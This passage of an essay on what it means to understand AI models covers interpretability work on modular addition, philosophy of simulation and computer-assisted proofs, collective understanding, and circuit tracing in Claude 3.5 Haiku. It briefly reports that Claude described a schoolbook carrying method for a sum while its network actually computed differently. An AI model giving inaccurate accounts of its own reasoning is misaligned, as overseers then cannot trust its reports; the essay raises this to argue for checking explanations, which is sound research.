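Five months later, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that a very similar network can add in another way. They trained transformers on addition modulo 59. Some had normal attention, the part of a transformer that sets how much each position in the input contributes. In others, they fixed the attention so that both numbers always counted equally. Both kinds reached perfect accuracy and usually arranged the numbers in circles.

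The networks with normal attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the *clock*. The ones with fixed attention used a method they call the *pizza*. It takes the point halfway between the two inputs, which lies inside the circle, and works out the answer from the direction of that point. This avoids multiplying the coordinates of the two inputs together, which is hard to do without normal attention. The scores for a possible answer *c* are

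clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. When it is zero, the pizza method fails because every answer gets the same score. This happens when the two numbers are opposite each other on a clock face, as 1 and 7 are, because the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no direction. The halfway point for 2 and 8 is also the centre, although their sum is different. For 1 and 3 the factor is 0.87, and the method works well.

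To tell the methods apart, the researchers reduced a network to one of its circles. The fixed-attention network then got only 32.8% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between *a* and *b*, as the pizza method predicts. The normal network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. On a single circle, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the fixed-attention network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%.

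Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the network's own. Both methods give the right answer to every sum when combined over several circles, so either would pass a test of final answers on either network. To tell which method each network uses, one has to look at its scores or its intermediate steps.

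The clock account of the original network still held after these findings, but it did not generalise to all small transformers. Zhong and colleagues also trained many one-layer transformers with different widths and degrees of attention, and only 34.31% of those that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in circles at all. They described some of the other shapes, such as lines and looping curves, but left the methods behind them for later work.

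### Proofs as a measure of how much an account explains

Researchers had several accounts and wanted to measure how much of a network each one explained. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using an account to prove that the network is accurate. If the account captures how the network works, the proof can be short, because one argument covers many inputs.

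"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" gives proofs of accuracy for 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. In these networks, attention gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the next number down, and the network copies whatever gets the most weight. The longest proof runs the network on all 17 million or so inputs. It establishes the true accuracy, 99.92% on average, and requires no understanding of the network. A proof that uses part of this account of the algorithm needs about four million times less computation and guarantees an accuracy of 95.3%. One that uses more of the account needs about a sixteenth as much computation as that, but guarantees only 70.2%.

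The guarantee drops because a proof has to assume the worst about anything the account leaves out. Each part of a network contains small errors with no apparent pattern. In practice these errors mostly cancel out, but unless someone can show why, the proof must assume they all push towards the wrong answer.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the standard of short proofs to modular addition and found a gap in the earlier work. Nanda and colleagues had described the inputs and outputs of the layer of neurons, but not how the neurons computed the outputs from the inputs. Zhong and colleagues had checked what this layer does in their pizza network by running it on every input, which by that standard does not explain the layer at all.

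Yip and colleagues' explanation is that the neurons estimate an area. Students learn to estimate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles, and in these networks each neuron supplies one rectangle. With enough neurons, the total for a given frequency approaches an exact value:

∫ ReLU[cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)/2 + φ)] cos(*wc* + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here φ is an angle that varies from neuron to neuron over a full turn, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The right-hand side is the required score, apart from the factor for the distance from the centre.

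In the network the researchers studied most closely, the neurons' total missed the exact area by 3 to 5%, depending on the frequency. The lowest limit on this error that they could prove without trying every input was 48 to 70%. They attributed the gap to their incomplete understanding of how the errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. The gap is also a reason for caution about using proofs to measure understanding, since somebody could predict a network's behaviour very well and still be unable to prove much about it. A loose guarantee may mean that the account misses something in the network, or only that nobody has found the right mathematics.

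The same study found that the clock formula matched the network's scores better than the pizza formula did, although the network was a pizza network. The clock formula's fit was 0.98, where 1 is perfect, and the pizza formula's was 0.86. The cause was a set of weaker waves at twice each main frequency, which help most where the pizza method is weak. Zhong and colleagues had noticed extra circles of this kind in their own network and judged that they contributed little to its final predictions. That may be right, but an explanation of the scores has to include the extra waves.

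### The account applied to related networks

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The shuffles of a row of cards form another. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) generalized the clock algorithm to other groups. It replaced each rotation with a matrix, a table of numbers that represents the operation, and combined operations by multiplying their matrices.

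*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) unifies clock and pizza networks differently, proposing that both carry out the same algorithm at a more abstract level. The algorithm resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after several divisions. If a number below 15 leaves 2 when divided by 3, and 3 when divided by 5, it must be 8. Similarly, each frequency in a network rules out some answers, and only the right answer fits every frequency. For example, frequency 14 could hardly separate 17 from 25, but frequency 35 could.

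Whether the clock and the pizza are two algorithms or one depends on what someone wants to know. Predicting which sums a network will get wrong after it loses all but one of its circles requires knowing which of the two it uses. The description they share is better for explaining why both kinds of network use several frequencies.

Researchers had more trouble explaining multiplication modulo a prime number, such as 113, than addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) applied the Fourier analysis that had worked for addition and found that the network used all frequencies equally. It did not attempt a full explanation. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a workshop paper, the even spread came from the researchers' tool. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: the powers in order are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and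 1. To multiply 2 by 6, which are the second and third powers, one can add 2 and 3 and read off the fifth power, which is 5, the same as 12 minus 7. If researchers relabel the numbers by their place in such a list before applying Fourier analysis, a few frequencies stand out again, and the network turns out to multiply by adding these places.

The experts studying such a network could inspect its weights all along, and they knew the best existing account of a similar network. This matters for B, whose estimate of two weeks rests on its specialists' work on earlier models. Such experience sometimes helps. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) followed Nanda and colleagues' analysis on an image generator that had learned to add, and found waves and trigonometric rules there too. But with multiplication, the habit of looking for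 the same waves in the same way made the answer harder to see.

### What someone who holds the account can do

A student who has learned the clock account from Nanda and colleagues' paper can work through 70 + 60 with only a pocket calculator and explain why 25 comes close at frequency 14. She can predict that the network's answers will stay correct if frequency 20 is deleted, and that deleting frequency 35 would do real damage. If she forgets the formula for the score, she can derive it again from the rule for adding angles. She holds the account by any of the tests that ability accounts suggest, while a friend who has a copy of all 227,000 weights but has never read the paper does not hold it.

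Her account also leaves a good deal unexplained. The formulas fit 433 neurons well, but she has no such description of the other 79. She knows that the neurons' outputs contain products of sines and cosines, but not how neurons that only add their inputs and set negative results to zero produce them. Yip and colleagues' explanation would be of limited help because it concerns networks with fixed attention, and hers has the normal kind. She can still predict the deletions correctly, and she can say what her account is missing.

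She is worse off if someone hands her a fixed-attention network without telling her that it is different. It gets every sum right and its numbers lie in circles, so she applies the clock. She then wrongly predicts that if the network kept only one circle, its mistakes would be unrelated to the difference between the two inputs. Testing more sums would not reveal her error, because the network answers them all correctly. She would have to delete the other circles from this particular network, as Zhong and colleagues did, and look at the mistakes it makes.

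## Understanding a climate simulation with a computer's help

The student who knows the clock account needs a calculator to find the cosine of 242.1°, and nobody would say she understands the network less for using one. If she instead forgot the account, loaded the weights, and had a computer run any sum she chose, she would get more answers, and faster, but it is less clear that she would understand anything.

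Philosophers have discussed this problem most fully for climate simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) describes a simulation, in the narrow sense, as a program that works out step by step roughly how a mathematical model behaves. Scientists write the equations of a climate model, so they start out knowing far more about it than anyone knows about a newly trained network. Even so, they often cannot explain why a run produced one figure rather than another.

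### Humphreys's two definitions

*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines any process as opaque to a person at a certain time if she does not know all of its "epistemically relevant elements" at that time. In a simulation, these elements are the computations. The process is *essentially* opaque to her if her nature makes it impossible for her ever to know them all. San Pedro's *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* points out that the first kind of opacity can disappear as she learns more, but the second depends on her mental capacities and stays.

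The first definition concerns what someone knows now, so opacity in this sense is close to a lack of held understanding. The refusals of B's model are opaque to its specialists today but may not be in two weeks. Essential opacity would also rule out available understanding, because more time would not help.

Humphreys believes that simulations are essentially opaque to human beings, since no person or group could check so many computations. Newman (2015), in *Epistemic opacity, confirmation holism and technical debt*, disagrees and attributes the opacity to developers who neglect good software engineering. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity, in both simulations and machine learning, does not come from people's limitations.

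### Opacity as a disposition

In *Opacity thought through*, Beisbart (2021) objects that Humphreys never says which elements are relevant. If they are large, such as the state of the model at the end of each simulated year, a scientist can know them all, so the simulation is not opaque. If they are single additions, nobody can know them all, but it is doubtful that every addition matters, since scientists use instruments without knowing every detail of how they work.

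Beisbart also thinks that someone could know every element of a simulation without understanding it. He imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who knows and has checked every computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable rose above 1 at a certain step, and that one step earlier it was above 0.8 and two other variables were above 0.1. But she may not realise that these earlier values are the reason for the later one. She also may not be able to say what would have happened if one of the computations had gone wrong.

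He therefore defines opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A simulation run is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have built the simulation and run it for the first time would find it difficult to know and understand why its outcome arose. It would be wrong to define opacity as mere ignorance, because people fail to understand many things only because they have never looked into them. It would also be wrong to define it as the impossibility of understanding, because then nobody could overcome it.

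By this definition, the refusals are opaque because three specialists would need two weeks to understand them, not because nobody at B has started work. The definition also separates how hard something is to understand from whether anyone understands it, which are easy to confuse. A unit with two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 is hardly opaque, even if its file goes unopened for years, but nobody understands the unit until someone opens the file.

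### A sea-level rise of 0.44 metres

Beisbart's main example is HadCM3, a climate model from the British Met Office. It has two components, the atmosphere and the ocean, which exchange information once per simulated day. In one application the model gave a rise in average sea level of 0.44 m from 1990 to 2100. Beisbart asks what it would take to know why the model gave this figure, and what it would take to understand why. (Whether the real sea will rise by 0.44 m is a separate matter.)

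An explanation of the figure could work at any of three levels. At the physical level it would trace currents through the computer's circuits, and at the computational level it would go through the arithmetic. Both are far too long for anyone to know. The third level is that of the model itself, with its winds, temperatures and ocean currents, and here a scientist needs to know only three things:

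- the state from which the simulated climate started
- the equations that govern how it changes
- that the program solves those equations closely enough

She can look up the first two. To check the third, scientists run the program on problems whose solutions they already know, which takes work but often gives good evidence. She then knows that the model gave 0.44 m because that figure follows from those equations and that starting point. So *knowing* why is fairly easy, and she could even learn it from a colleague she trusts.

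*Understanding* why is much harder, because Beisbart follows Hills in requiring a person to draw conclusions about similar cases. Suppose someone changes the cloud scheme, the simplified mathematical description that a global model uses because clouds are too small to represent one by one. If the new scheme makes clouds reflect a little more sunlight, a scientist may well guess that the sea will rise less, but she cannot tell whether the figure will be 0.43 m or 0.32 m. The equations have no exact solution that she could write down. She could not work through them by hand either, because at one step per half-hour, the 110 years take about 1.9 million steps, each with a great many calculations. Nor could she work backwards from a rise of 0.32 m to a change in the cloud scheme that would produce it.

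### Running the model again

She could answer the first of these questions by changing the cloud scheme and running the program again. Climate scientists routinely repeat runs from slightly different starting points, compare versions of a model, and alter single values, such as how quickly substances spread through the ocean. If a person may use a computer to draw a conclusion, it seems she can draw these conclusions after all.

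Beisbart replies that a run takes a lot of computing time. The scientist cannot draw the conclusion without that time, and even if she gets it, she has to wait for the result, so she does not draw the conclusion immediately. His definition requires only that understanding be difficult, which it is if every small question takes that much computing time. He cites a measurement in which a low-resolution version of HadCM3 needed about four hours on one type of processor to simulate one month. At that rate, simulating 1990 to 2100 would take 220 days.

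Another philosopher, Johannes Lenhard, suggests that scientists can learn from repeated runs until they no longer need the computer for such questions. *Learning Through Simulation* makes a similar claim about mental simulations, such as imagining a tilted glass to work out when the water would spill. People may get the answer before they have any idea what it is based on, but repetition can make the basis clearer. Beisbart grants that the method helps, but says that it takes a lot of resources and mostly teaches rough rules, such as that rainfall rises when a certain value rises. It also doesn't prepare scientists for changes outside the model, such as a hardware fault.

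Lenhard's suggestion seems right, but it doesn't help someone who claims to understand a simulation before she has learned from it. A study that Beisbart mentions supports this. Collins and colleagues altered several values in a climate model in 2007 and found only small changes in the average temperature. They had the results of all their runs, but wrote that the next stage was to understand why the changes were so small.

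### A person and a computer as one agent

All these replies treat the scientist and her computer as separate, which some philosophers reject. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that a person's surroundings can be an active part of her thinking. Their best-known example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the information he needs in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and sets off for 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers hold that he believed the museum was there even before he looked, just as other people believe things they are not thinking about.

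Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, in *External Representations and Scientific Understanding*, apply this idea to scientific models. They define understanding as the ability to make correct what-if inferences, and say that someone who can make more, or more precise, inferences understands more. Their example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counters occupy a checkerboard, and a counter moves to a random empty square if too few of its neighbours are of its own kind. The board ends up highly segregated even if counters move only when less than a third of their neighbours are of their own kind. Hardly anyone could work this out unaided, because each move changes the neighbourhood for others, but people can do it easily with a board or a computer. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski conclude that understanding belongs to the scientist and computer as a pair, not to either alone.

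Beisbart leaves this possibility open. He says one might answer that a question about how people relate to simulations has to keep the two apart. He finds this answer plausible but isn't sure of it, since scientists are allowed to check a program by running it. He doesn't think he has to decide, because he has other replies.

### Networks are cheap to run

Those other replies are much weaker for neural networks. A language model usually answers a short question within seconds, and an ordinary computer can run the small network for addition modulo 113 on all 12,769 sums almost at once. So neither computing time nor waiting is an obstacle, and getting the answer takes no skill.

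Being able to rerun a network is not enough to understand it. Developer B could rerun its model when training ended, but still could not tell the hospital why the model refuses its nurses. Yet if answers from a rerun count as a person's own conclusions, anyone with a copy of a network, even a stolen one, can predict its output for any input and see what changes when she alters a weight. By Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's measure, she and her computer would then understand the network extremely well, and B would have understood its model as soon as training ended.

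Networks are in one respect harder to explain than HadCM3. It was easy to know why HadCM3 gave 0.44 m because scientists had written its equations about air and water, and an explanation could stay at that level. Nobody wrote equations about nurses and doses for B's model. "It refused because that follows from these weights and this question" explains the refusal at the level of the arithmetic, where Beisbart thinks nobody can know the details. He leaves it to later research whether machine learning is more opaque than simulation, but the lack of such equations is a good reason to think it is.

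The extended view can avoid crediting the thief with understanding in more than one way. One is to point out that Schelling's checkerboard represents a city, but a copy of a network is the same network again, so running it is an experiment on the network itself. The owner of an aeroplane could find out what swept-back wings do by fitting them and taking off, but this would not show that she understood flight. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski themselves say that people can use scale models to find out how something behaves without trying to understand why, and a copy of a network is such a model at full size. This also answers Beisbart's doubt about checking. Scientists may run a program to look for errors or to improve their understanding of it, but the run itself is not the understanding.

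This reply is incomplete. Suppose someone trained a second network to predict what the first one will do. The second network would represent the first, but its user would know no more than before about why the first one refuses anything.

A better reply is based on what the person contributes. Toon, in *Where is the understanding?*, describes an engineer, Barbara, who can explain Dutch roll, a complicated rocking motion of aircraft, only with pen and paper. She writes down simplified equations, sketches the plane, draws arrows around the wings to show how it will move, and then sketches its next position. Toon says that she understands Dutch roll and that the paper is part of how she understands it. If someone asks about a jet with swept-back wings, she can work that out too. She contributes at every stage by reading what is on the paper and deciding what to put there next, whereas the thief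 only types in a question and reads the answer.

Toon contrasts Barbara with Tom, who has only the web address of an online course on Dutch roll. Tom does not understand Dutch roll, although he might after working through the course. To exclude him, Toon borrows conditions from Clark and Chalmers that a device must be reliably available and easy to consult, and that its user must trust it automatically. He adds that we are reluctant to credit people with understanding if they take a long time to answer. These conditions exclude Tom, and they would probably exclude B's two weeks of research. But they don't exclude a copy of a network on a laptop, which is always available, runs in seconds, and can be fully trusted to reproduce the network's outputs. Barbara differs from the thief because she sees how one step leads to the next.

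Someone who has the small network's weights and a computer, but no account of how the network works, can switch off any of its 512 neurons to see what happens. But there are 2<sup>512</sup> combinations she could switch off, and she doesn't know which are worth trying. The student who knows the clock account would test frequency 35 first.

A defender of the extended view could point out that the person with the weights would get the right answer as soon as someone told her to remove that frequency, but she would then be relying on another person's account to choose the experiment. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's view can accommodate this point, since they say that understanding a model includes judging which of its parts matter most and foreseeing which new ingredients would fit. They also distinguish people who merely use a simulation from those who understand how it works. Counting correct answers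 is therefore a poor measure of understanding when a machine can supply any number of them. It would be better to ask whether the person knows which changes make a difference.

B can still learn something useful from reruns. This afternoon its staff could write 500 questions like those nurses ask, run them all, and tell the hospital how many the model refused. They could then add a ward's name to each question and see whether the model refuses fewer. If it does, they would know that the addition affects refusals, and their specialists would have a place to start. They would not know whether the model had responded to the ward, the longer question, or a word that ward names share, and they would need an idea of what to vary next.

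## Mathematical proofs that no single person holds

At company A, a single engineer knew how the model's refusals worked. An account of a whole language model would probably be too much for one person, so a team would have to divide it up, keep much of it in documents and leave some of the work to programs. Mathematicians have had proofs of this kind for fifty years. Their experience is a favourable test for the view that a derivable account is enough, because a written proof, unlike a file of weights, is meant to be read.

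In these cases, three things may not all be true at once: a person or program has checked that every step of the proof follows, the proof is stored where people can consult it, and somebody understands it well enough to say why the result holds and use that reason on related problems.

### The four-colour theorem

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that countries sharing a border differ. They supposed that some maps need five colours, took the smallest of these, and showed that it can't exist. If it contained a country with only three neighbours, for example, removing that country would leave a smaller map, for which four colours are enough. The three neighbours would use at most three of them, leaving one for the removed country, so the original map would not need five.

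Other arrangements of countries are much harder to rule out. Appel and Haken listed well over a thousand, proved that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them, and used a computer to show that none could occur in it. The computation took about 1,200 hours, and nobody could repeat it by hand.

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that a proof has to be *surveyable*, meaning that a mathematician can look it over, follow each step and be convinced. No mathematician had seen the computer's part of the four-color proof, so Tymoczko concluded that accepting the theorem changes the concept of proof and lets something like an experiment into mathematics. He imagined a Martian genius, Simon, who at first publishes ordinary proofs and later writes only that he has verified a result himself. The other Martians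 trust him so much that they accept "Simon says" as a step in their proofs. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer has the same form, though he granted that we have better evidence that the computer is reliable.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability concerns how people find out that they have a proof, not what a proof is. People had always used aids such as paper, and the computer was another.

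Teller seems right about checking, and later events support him. In 2005 Georges Gonthier finished a version of the proof for a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of an argument written in a formal language. According to The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask*, Thomas Hales did the same for his proof about the densest way to pack spheres, after referees had spent years on it and could not certify all of it. But Gonthier's work did little to change people's understanding of the theorem. Many mathematicians can explain the strategy, but none can say why each arrangement fails, except that the program found a way to recolour it. There may be no further reason, in which case those who know the strategy understand about as much as there is to understand.

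### The classification of finite simple groups

People, rather than computers, worked out nearly every step in the classification of finite simple groups. A simple group doesn't break down into smaller groups, much as a prime number has no smaller factors. Under the classification, every finite simple group belongs to one of 18 infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The proof fills more than 10,000 pages across several hundred articles, which about a hundred authors published mostly between the 1950s and the 1980s.

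Daniel Gorenstein, who had done most to organise the classification of finite simple groups, announced in 1983 that it was complete. He mistakenly believed that Geoffrey Mason had finished the proof for one class, the quasithin groups. Mason had written about 800 pages but had not finished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of about 1,200 pages.

For about twenty years, mathematicians relied on a part of the proof that no one had. A person can test her understanding of a zip or a flush toilet by trying to explain how it works, but a member of a group who assumes that a colleague has a certain part of an account has no reason to try explaining it. Dividing an account among people therefore gives them another way to overestimate what they understand.

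Even so, Aschbacher was calm about mistakes. He thought a proof that long almost certainly contained errors, but that any one of them was very unlikely to be hard to repair. A reader who had only the pages could not make that judgment, because she could see that a step failed but not how to fix it. The specialists knew why the theorem ought to hold and what else they could try if an argument failed. Referees had checked the articles one at a time and libraries stored them, but the confidence that the whole proof would survive an error came from people who understood it.

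Those people were growing old, and young mathematicians had little reason to enter a field whose main problem was solved. Gorenstein, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon therefore set out to write a single, shorter proof that others could learn from. The first volume came out in 1994, two years after Gorenstein's death, and by 2023 there were ten, with more to come. Mathematicians have spent forty years on this because storing the articles was not enough to keep the proof understood.

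### The 722 manuscripts of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the manuscripts address 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems OpenAI had set the model, and that OpenAI claims full solutions to 63% of the 372. The average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT's Pro service. About 42% came with a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step.

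Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, none of the three had a Lean proof. A proof can evidently be stored and look finished before anyone has checked it.

The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The model's 199-page paper states that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Lean's standard library. A competent reader can confirm that those nine lines mean what they should, let the computer check the rest, and have excellent grounds for believing the theorem without knowing why it is true.

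Reading the statement is not always easy. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (2026) examined ten results that OpenAI had published in August and distinguished whether the steps are valid from whether the formal statement expresses the original question. The computer had checked 20.6 megabytes of proof. People still had to read 55.6 kilobytes of statements, about 1/379 as much, but these contained 218 new definitions. If a definition is wrong, a valid proof may not answer the original question. For example, if somebody defined a map so that no two countries ever touched, the four-colour theorem would have a one-line proof, and a proof assistant would accept it.

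On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Later that month, no one was known to have read the 166-page paper in full, according to *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026). There was also a version of the proof in Lean, which a computer checked. But *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that the Lean code often imposes stronger conditions than the matching results in the paper, so the code doesn't guarantee that the paper's argument is correct. Anders Hansen of Cambridge, whose team reported the mismatch, thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the computer checked a different proof from the one people are trying to read.

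Many mathematicians objected to the release because of its effect on mathematical understanding. The Association for Human Mathematics (2026), in its *AHM Statement on OpenAI's October 6 Release of Mathematical Documents*, complained that mathematicians had not asked for the work. In an earlier letter, quoted in Mint's *OpenAI vs Mathematicians*, 25 leading mathematicians had called solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and warned that ideas from AI would never come fully alive unless people developed them and passed them on. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, had little patience with the Association's complaint, and asked readers to imagine G. H. Hardy saying the same to the self-taught Ramanujan. But he too wrote about understanding as something still to come, saying he had no doubt that "if and when" the relevant mathematicians understood the new ideas,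 they could do all sorts of new things with them.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) goes further and claims that a verified proof no human can read transmits a single bit, "verified" or "not verified". But that bit can be quite useful, since it lets people stop looking for a counterexample and shows that the argument is worth their time. The file also contains every step, so a patient reader may learn more from it.

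How much work a reader must still do to understand a proof depends on how it is organised. Mathematicians usually prove a useful intermediate result once and then cite it, which shortens the proof and gives readers something to take away. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared formal proofs with versions that lack such shortcuts. The AI-written proofs achieved 31% of the possible compression, against 73% for those in mathlib, a large library built by human mathematicians. Automated tools accounted for part of the difference, but among proofs that used none, the figures were still 55% for AI-written proofs and 86% for mathlib. On Wilkenfeld's theory, which ties understanding to compact representations, the AI-written proofs leave more of this work to the reader.

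OpenAI seems to accept that this work remains, since in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* it promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results. At the time of the release, many of the results were at best ones that mathematicians could come to understand. Mathematicians had the files and the training, and could perhaps have estimated how many months a given paper would take. Hardly anyone on either side of the quarrel said this meant they already understood the results.

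### Whether a group can understand

It is hard to say in what sense a community knows a result if none of its members has read the proof, and *A software infrastructure proposal for mathematical research with AI agents* (2026) leaves this question open. The classification raises a milder form of the question, because each part has been read by someone but perhaps nobody has read them all.

One simple view is that a group understands something only if most or all of its members do. This implies that mathematicians as a group do not understand the classification of finite simple groups, since hardly any of them do. It also implies, oddly, that a hospital whose technicians understand its ventilators would stop understanding them if it hired enough people who don't, such as cleaners.

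Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, argues that groups can understand. He compares the case in which people are most willing to say that a group understands with an unconvincing case, and asks which differences matter. His work with Van Kerkhove makes the idea easier to accept, because they judge understanding by what someone can do rather than by a special state of mind. Gorenstein's colleagues in the 1980s would be a fairly convincing case, since someone who asked them what would follow if one assumption were dropped could expect them to find the right specialist and come back with an answer. An unconvincing case would be a hundred people who each owned one volume of the proof and never spoke to each other.

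Critics reply that only the members think. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* argues that reflecting carefully on examples of people solving problems together establishes nothing substantive about whether the group itself thinks. A related worry is that if understanding a subject means grasping how its parts fit together, as Kvanvig holds, then a group whose members each grasp only one part may not understand the subject.

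This objection is strong when nobody knows how the parts fit together. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that some medical papers reported that fish oil makes blood less viscous, while others linked viscous blood to Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation in fingers and toes. Specialists understood each finding, but papers on one topic rarely cited papers on the other. Until Swanson connected the findings, no researcher or group of researchers could have explained why fish oil might help. The objection is weaker when one member of a group knows the outline and whom to ask for the details.

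In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) define collective understanding without requiring a collective mind. A group has it if its members understand complementary parts, can locate and combine the relevant expertise, can examine disagreements, and can keep doing all this as evidence and membership change. No member has to understand everything. A repository that contains the answer is only a resource until people can connect it with what they know, so OpenAI's repository was only a resource on the day it opened. Zhu, Lu and Ding call collective understanding a "capacity", but most of what they require is ability in the stricter sense, something the members can do now. By this standard, the specialists on finite groups understood most of the classification in 1983, but not the quasithin case.

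### Naur on programs and the people who wrote them

The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur gave a reason to doubt that documents can ever fully convey an understanding of a program. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that programmers produce a theory of the code as well as the code itself. He used "theory" to mean a kind of know-how. Programmers who have it can explain how the program relates to the real-world matters it handles, justify each part, and see how best to change it to meet a new demand.

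Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a machine. The group that wrote it gave it to a second group, who wanted to extend it, along with annotated code, full documentation and personal advice. In several major cases the second group proposed additions that ignored facilities already built into the design and would have spoiled its simplicity. The first group saw the problem at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Years later, after other programmers had maintained the compiler without the first group's help, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective. Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, and that nobody can rebuild that theory from documents alone. He advised people left with such a program to consider writing a new one.

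One compiler can't prove so general a claim. But Naur's second group had skill, documents and advisers, more than most people inherit, and still missed what the first group saw immediately. The engineer's successors at company A might have the same trouble with her forty pages of notes. They could repeat that the model refuses nurses who ask in milligrams but not think of the veterinary surgeons.

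His argument fits neural networks less well, because no one had a theory of the trained network that people could later lose. Nanda and colleagues worked out the clock account from the weights, with no author to advise them. If a company loses the people who hold an account, others may still derive a new one from the network, just as Aschbacher and Smith wrote their own proof after Mason left his unfinished. But the new people have to do the research, and until they finish, the company is in the same position as developer B was.

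### What a team would have to be able to do

Suppose three people at company A now each hold part of the account of the refusals. One knows the features that respond to doses, another knows how the model handles different languages, and a third knows how retraining changes both. If the hospital asks whether next week's version will refuse a nurse who asks in Portuguese about a child's dose, none of them can answer alone.

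Each of the three must be able to reason about changed cases in her own area, not just point to a file. Somebody must also know enough of the outline to see that the question involves all three areas. Otherwise the hospital will probably get a confident answer from the specialist on doses, who doesn't know that the language matters. The three must then reach the answer by combining what they already know. If they must first run experiments on how the language features affect the dosing features, they are still discovering that part of the account. In that case the team has only available understanding for this question, even if it holds the account for questions in English.

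The three team members also need to know which parts of their account are missing. Gorenstein's announcement went wrong because others thought a missing part was finished. A team could guard against this by having each member periodically explain her part to the other two.

The specialists can leave much of the detail to documents and machines. They may keep their sixty exceptions in a table and let a program trace the features, just as Barbara the engineer needs paper to explain Dutch roll. But if the program also determines which parts are relevant and what follows from them, the specialists would be no better placed than the staff of company C, who could only print out explanations. This is so even if one counts a person and a machine as one agent.

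Testing the three separately would not show whether they can combine what they know. The written prediction test for a single engineer would also work for the team, provided that the questions require knowledge from more than one person's area. Zhu and colleagues propose a similar check for when responsibility passes to a new group. The new group has to find and combine the relevant expertise, explain the limits of its understanding, apply that understanding, and say which questions remain open. They warn that passing such a check does not establish complete understanding, and that handing over the documents does not even establish continuity. If the specialist on languages resigns, the remaining members should be tested on the Portuguese question again.

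## Tracing single answers of a large language model

The three specialists at company A knew how one model's refusals work in general. Researchers who study real language models usually start much smaller, with one prompt and the next word the model produces.

The easiest way to get an account of an answer is to ask the model for one. When Anthropic asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described the method children learn at school, adding the last digits and carrying the 1. The researchers then traced the computation and found that one part of the network estimated the total while another worked out its last digit. Claude may have learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but it had to develop its own way of doing them. Researchers therefore still have to check a model's explanation against what the network does.

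### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to its capital, or it might have memorised the answer from its training text. The output is the same either way, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), using a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025).

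They began by building a more readable copy of the model, which they call a replacement model. Its units are features instead of neurons, and the researchers trained them to reproduce the output of each layer of Haiku's neurons. Training minimised the sum

reconstruction error + λ × penalty for active features

The second term keeps most features inactive at any moment, and λ sets its weight. Haiku's copy has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

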